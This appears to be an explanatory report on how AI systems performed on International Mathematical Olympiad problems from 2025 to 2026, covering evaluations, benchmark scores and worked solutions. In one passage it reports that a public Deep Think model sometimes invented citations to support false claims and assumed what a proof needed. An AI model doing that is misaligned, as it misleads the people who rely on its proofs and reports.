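Spacing the gaps so that large square tiles fit between them reduces the number of tiles needed. In a 4 by 4 grid, the diagonal method needs six tiles, but the arrangement below needs five. Each letter marks a tile and each dot marks a gap.

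```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The full-size version has 1,936 square tiles of side 45 and 176 rectangles around the border, or 2,112 in total. Nothing in the problem hints at this pattern, but people can find it. *IMO 2025* describes its author doing so in under half an hour, and Chen notes that the floor of the airport nearest the exam site has the same design. MathArena's marking scheme gives a point for a construction that achieves the answer, and no AI system earned any credit, so Burnham inferred that no LLM had found it.

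Proving that 2,112 is the minimum is harder still, because the proof must cover every possible arrangement of the gaps and every way of tiling around them. One clue comes from reading the gaps from the top row to the bottom and counting those in the longest series that moves steadily right and in the longest that moves steadily left. When the gaps lie on the diagonal, the counts are 2,025 and 1. In the best arrangement, each is 45. In both cases, the number of tiles is 2,025 plus the two counts, minus 3.

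A theorem of Erdős and Szekeres guarantees that the two lengths multiply to at least 2025, so they must add up to at least 90. This would give the answer if one could also prove that no tiling uses fewer tiles than the formula gives. The blogger thought of the theorem too, but tried for ten minutes to find that proof without success.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said he probably couldn't solve P6 even with months to work on it and a big hint. He thought models were better at problems with many small steps than at hard combinatorics, which often needs a leap of insight. His colleague Sheryl Hsu said the team had used a lot of computing power on P6, but the model had replied "No answer".

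Wei's distinction is close to Burnham's between grinding and creativity. Burnham would have preferred a somewhat easier problem of the same kind as P6, such as P5 from 2024, which the public version of Deep Think got wrong all six times he tried it. The stronger version that won gold might have solved it, but no problem on the 2025 exam could show whether it would have.

### Five proofs from single submissions

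Burnham did consider the systems' reliability one real accomplishment. Each system could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps. He found this especially interesting because software can't directly check a proof in ordinary language, yet mathematicians have clear standards for what makes one valid. If LLMs can learn to meet those standards, they may also become reliable in other fields where people recognise good work when they see it.

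A single submission could draw on more than one attempt. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel, and Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had also scaled up parallel computing, partly by using multiple agents. The reliability therefore came from the whole process of writing and selecting proofs, but that is the kind of reliability that matters to someone who sees only the final answer.

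OpenAI's model gave no answer to P6, which is also a point in its favour. Brown said mathematicians often complained that earlier models gave convincing but wrong answers to problems they couldn't solve. One Stanford professor had been sending him the same hard problem to try on each new reasoning model. The IMO model couldn't solve it either, but this time it recognised that it had failed.

The marking deserves some caution. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to assess proofs on the spot, without the discussion among coordinators that normally keeps marks consistent. But a commenter who read both companies' published answers to P1, P4 and P5 expected full marks for all of them, despite finding OpenAI's P4 proof roundabout.

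### Whether proofs are hard to check

The LessWrong objection to OpenAI's claims of generality is that a computer can in principle check any proof once someone translates it into a formal language. This objection also applies to Burnham's hopes for other fields.

Harmonic's system strengthens this objection, because it does much of the translation itself. According to *Aristotle*, the system writes an informal proof, breaks it into short lemmas, translates them into Lean and searches for a formal proof of each. If it can't prove some of them, it revises the list and tries again. It can also retrain on its own failed attempts at a problem. People translated only the original problem statements, and a separate program handled geometry outside Lean.

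On P4, one of the informal drafts confused a sequence that always decreases with one that eventually becomes constant. The system repaired the mistake while formalising the argument, a way of finding errors that has no equivalent for a business plan.

But formal checking was still difficult in practice. Le Duc and Liberti found GPT-5 so poor at turning its own proofs into Lean that people had to write much of the code. By November 2025 the two had certified only the proof of P3. The gold-medal systems also did not have Lean available during the exam. Wei argued that informal proofs pose difficulties common to many other tasks, and that informal reasoning applies to far more of the world than formalisation does.

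This reply supports Burnham's finding that LLMs produced rigorous proofs on the exam without an outside checker. It gives less support to the hope that they will be as reliable elsewhere. Experts almost always agree on whether a short proof is valid, so developers can get consistent judgements to train on. The finding is most relevant to fields with similar agreement, and much less relevant where experts disagree or where the results of a decision take years to appear.

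The two systems differed greatly in the quality of their writing, which a proof checker can't judge. Google's proofs are polished, while OpenAI's are full of sentence fragments and, as Hyperbolic complained, undefined terms such as "sunny partners". Wei called the style "a little atrocious" but said the team knew how to make the proofs readable and hadn't tried hard to. The team considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite them, but posted the originals for transparency.

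## What later tests showed, from October 2025 to late 2026

Burnham ended the August essay by looking to other evaluations for signs of ability beyond medium olympiad problems. Several evaluations appeared within a year, and they covered the range of difficulty missing from the 2025 exam.

### Two harder problems for the public Deep Think

Epoch AI published the first, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, in October 2025. Google commissioned it but left Epoch in control of the text. Epoch tested the public version of Deep Think, which Google described as a "variation" of the gold-medal model. Google reported that this version scored 61% on the 2025 IMO, or about 26 points, enough for a bronze. Epoch considered the score uninformative for the reasons Burnham had given, so it turned to P5 and P6 of the 2024 IMO, whose difficulty ratings of 35 and 40 fall within the gap in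 the 2025 exam's ratings. Deep Think tried each problem ten times and never solved either.

P5 is the better test of creativity, because the usual olympiad techniques hardly help. Turbo the snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, from the top row to the bottom. Each row in between has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he remembers where it was and starts again from the top row. Contestants must find the fewest attempts that guarantee he gets across. Trying the columns one by one takes up to 2,023 attempts, so a natural guess is that the answer is close to that.

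The answer is 3. On the first attempt, Turbo walks along the second row until he finds its monster. Every square below that monster is safe, since its column can't hold another. He can reach the square just beneath it from the left or the right. The single monster in the third row can block only one of these routes, so one of the next two attempts succeeds.

If the monster is at the end of its row, only one route exists. Turbo then starts beside it and goes down the board in a diagonal staircase, away from that end. If he meets another monster, he knows the rest of its row is safe, so on the third attempt he follows that row back to the end column and goes straight down.

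Deep Think gave the right number four times out of ten, but its strategy didn't work. Turbo would go down two adjacent columns and then supposedly be certain to succeed on a third attempt, which Deep Think never described. Four of the other six answers were 2,022.

The task in P6 is to find how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take for a certain kind of function f. The correct answer is 2, but Deep Think answered 1 in nine of its ten attempts. In the tenth, it found a function that produces two values, which is not easy, but then assumed what it needed to finish the proof. Unlike AlphaProof, Deep Think tried to build on general facts about the function, but it never got beyond the standard ones and sometimes invented citations to support false claims.

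Both problems were public before Deep Think's training data ended, so it may have trained on the solutions. A correct proof would have shown little, because the model could have reproduced one of those solutions. The failures are more informative, since training on the solutions should only have helped.

However, these results are weak evidence about the system that won gold. The public version lost at least nine points on the five problems that the gold version solved, and a model that has trouble with medium problems will usually fail on hard ones. The test did show that problems in the gap were still difficult for a leading public model. If the IMO had included such a problem in July, the result would have been worth knowing.

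The same evaluation suggests why creativity is hard to measure with scores alone. Deep Think scored a record 29% on the main part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of problems from advanced undergraduate to research level. The problem writers had rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each problem needed. Deep Think did somewhat worse on problems that needed more knowledge or precision (correlations of −0.22 and −0.24), but its results were barely correlated with the creativity ratings (−0.09). Epoch AI's explanation is that a solver that knows more has to invent less. This effect is smaller on olympiad problems because they require little background.

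### A test with thirty problems

The IMO's main weakness as a test is that it has only six problems a year. The advanced half of Google's IMO-ProofBench has 30, equivalent to five exams, and some are as hard as the hardest at the IMO. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the July 2025 gold-medal system scored 65.7% on it.

A score of 65.7% equals between 27 and 28 points on a 42-point exam, just short of the 29 needed for gold in 2024. The same system got 83% at the 2025 IMO. Thirty problems are a small sample, but the difference supports Burnham's view that the 2025 exam happened to suit the AI systems. Google's team had used this benchmark while preparing for the contest, and that use should have raised the 65.7% if it had any effect.

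Feng and colleagues' own system, Aletheia, scored 95.1%. It has three parts, all based on a newer version of Deep Think. One writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. The design resembles Huang and Yang's pipeline. Aletheia returned a solution to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 98.3% on those, so it hardly ever returned a wrong proof. In about half a year, the share of marks that Google's systems lost on hard olympiad problems had fallen from a third to a twentieth.

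Small open models test Burnham's argument even more directly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-2, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, earned a gold-medal score of 35 on the 2025 exam and failed P6, as Google's system did. The 2025 exam alone therefore could not distinguish the two.

The benchmark did separate them. In a March 2026 table, Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, Nemotron has 53.4% on the advanced half, 12 points below the gold system. On the basic half, which goes up to medium difficulty, Nemotron is slightly ahead, with 92.5% to 89%. This is what Burnham's argument would predict. The exact gap is uncertain, since an AI judge marked Nemotron's proofs while human experts marked Google's. (The table also gives Aletheia 91.9%, a little less than Feng and colleagues report.)

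### The problems that had defeated AI

By January 2026 the newer Deep Think had also solved P6 of the 2025 IMO, the tiling problem on which every system had scored zero. Feng and colleagues report that it used simple prompts and no internet access, but an extreme amount of computing. It also solved the snail problem completely, and P3 of the 2024 IMO with a minor mistake. These are the three combinatorics problems that AI systems had failed to solve at the 2024 and 2025 contests.

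Feng and colleagues warn that the model may have been exposed to all three problems. Its training data ended after the 2024 contest, and the 2025 problems had been public for six months. That is a good reason for caution, but exposure doesn't guarantee a solution. The public Deep Think may also have been exposed to the snail problem, and it failed all ten attempts.

If the January solution was genuine, a successor to the gold system closed the gap in six months. Burnham's reading of the July exam allowed for this, because the exam couldn't show how close the systems were to solving P6.

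There is also some evidence that the gold system had abilities that weren't visible in its IMO results. Three mathematicians had calculated certain constants in arithmetic geometry, called eigenweights, and Google included one of these calculations in an internal benchmark. No model could do it at first, but the gold system eventually found the correct answer. The mathematicians liked its argument so much that they replaced their own proofs with it. Burnham had also allowed for this possibility, but people outside Google couldn't have inferred it from five problems of medium difficulty.

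### The perfect scores of July 2026

The next IMO took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July 2026. Only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA News. Two Chinese companies, RedNote and Huawei, announced that their AI systems had also got full marks.

RedNote's result has the clearest official standing. The company said that it received the problems after the students had finished, allowed no human intervention and submitted its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading within a set time. The journalist Richard Chen (2026) noted in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's model, dots-note-3.0, is the lightest of a family of three. Huawei also announced 100% for its system, Celia, but the report doesn't specify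 who marked its solutions.

Other perfect scores came from tests that companies and individuals ran themselves. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 5 write four proofs for each problem, without tools or a separate procedure for checking and revising them. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24 proofs. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, chosen by Anthropic in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7. This goes well beyond the reliability Burnham had credited to the 2025 systems, which could generate many attempts and submit the best.

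Less careful tests can give the same model different scores. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four AI systems and reported 42 points for each, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a post by Cline, which makes a coding assistant, Kimi K3 scored 35. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in the title, scored 30 for about 12 cents. The gold cutoff was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

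### Burnham's test applied to 2026

Burnham would first ask how hard the 2026 problems were. Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) gives solutions but no difficulty ratings, so the table uses students' marks as a rough substitute. The US team came second and the UK team equal eighth. The US figures come from the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), and the median and AI marks come from Cline.

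| 2026 problem | Median student (of 7) | US team (of 42) | UK team (of 42) | Kimi K3 (of 7) | GLM 5.2 (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 7 | 42 | 42 | 7 | 7 |
| P2 | 1 | 28 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| P3 | 0 | 27 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| P4 | 7 | 42 | 42 | 7 | 7 |
| P5 | 2 | 38 | 41 | 7 | 7 |
| P6 | 0 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

P2, P3 and P6 were hard even for strong teams, but at least seven students solved each of them. By Chen's definitions, that suggests ratings between 30 and 45, the range missing from the 2025 exam. The scores in Cline's test spread out accordingly. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, solved only the three easier problems and would have won a bronze, while Kimi K3 would have won a comfortable gold. Observers would have learned much more about the systems they were comparing from an exam like this in 2025.

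Burnham's inside view also gives a different result for 2026, at least for P3. In that problem, two players, Liu Bang and Xiang Yu, share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. Contestants must find the largest share that Liu can guarantee.

Liu's best plan is to make pieces in the proportions 1 : 2 : 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ, which guarantees a share of 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). With one mark each, Liu divides the stick into 1/3 and 2/3 and is sure to get 2/3 in total.

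To show that Liu can't do better, Chen considers every group of Liu's n + 1 pieces. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups, counting the empty one, and each has a total length between 0 and 1, so two of the totals must differ by at most 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1). Xiang drops any pieces the two groups share, then cuts what remains into matching pairs. Because the players split each pair equally, Liu finishes ahead by no more than that difference.

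A more obvious plan is for Xiang to work on the two longest pieces at each step, either halving one or cutting it to match the other. Chen calls this a common approach and gives an example with five marks where it fails. So the obvious approach doesn't solve P3 of 2026, whereas it did solve P3 of 2025. The 2026 problem is much closer to what Burnham had wanted, a combinatorics problem that needs an idea but isn't brutally hard. Scores alone can't show whether each AI system found an idea like Chen's or reached a proof through long, routine work, so Burnham's advice to read the proofs still applies.

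Burnham also judged results against what people already knew, and by that standard the perfect scores were less surprising. Aletheia had already scored 95.1% on similar problems. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Burnham asked the mathematician Daniel Litt about the hardest problems AI could solve, and Litt treated an IMO gold as a good baseline for every frontier model.

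Unlike the earlier tests, the 2026 contest used new problems whose solutions no model could have trained on. It also showed that the ability had spread to light and cheap models. But several systems scored the full 42 points, so the IMO can no longer show which of them is best.

### Whether AI has new ideas

Burnham's later writing treated reliability and creativity separately. In May 2026 he described the 2025 IMO as an early model for grading work that is hard to check, building on the one accomplishment he had acknowledged in the essay. In August 2026 he still considered it an open question whether AI has "new ideas".

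In April 2026, Quanta Magazine described the summer of 2025 as an inflection point for AI in mathematics. The eigenweight calculation and the solution to P6 six months later support that view of the pace of progress. They are also consistent with Burnham's claim that we didn't learn much from the IMO, because AI can improve rapidly without one exam showing it.

Research mathematics gives more direct evidence than any olympiad of whether AI can come up with new ideas. In June 2026 the best model got six or seven of ten research problems basically right in the second round of First Proof, a test designed by mathematicians (Scientific American, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Willison's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) described OpenAI's solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost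 less than $2,000, though Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. Feng and colleagues describe a result that bears more closely on creativity. Without human help, Aletheia calculated the eigenweights in general, which the three mathematicians had not known how to do. It used techniques from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to them. These techniques already existed, but nobody had applied them to this problem, so the result could reflect either a new idea or very wide knowledge.
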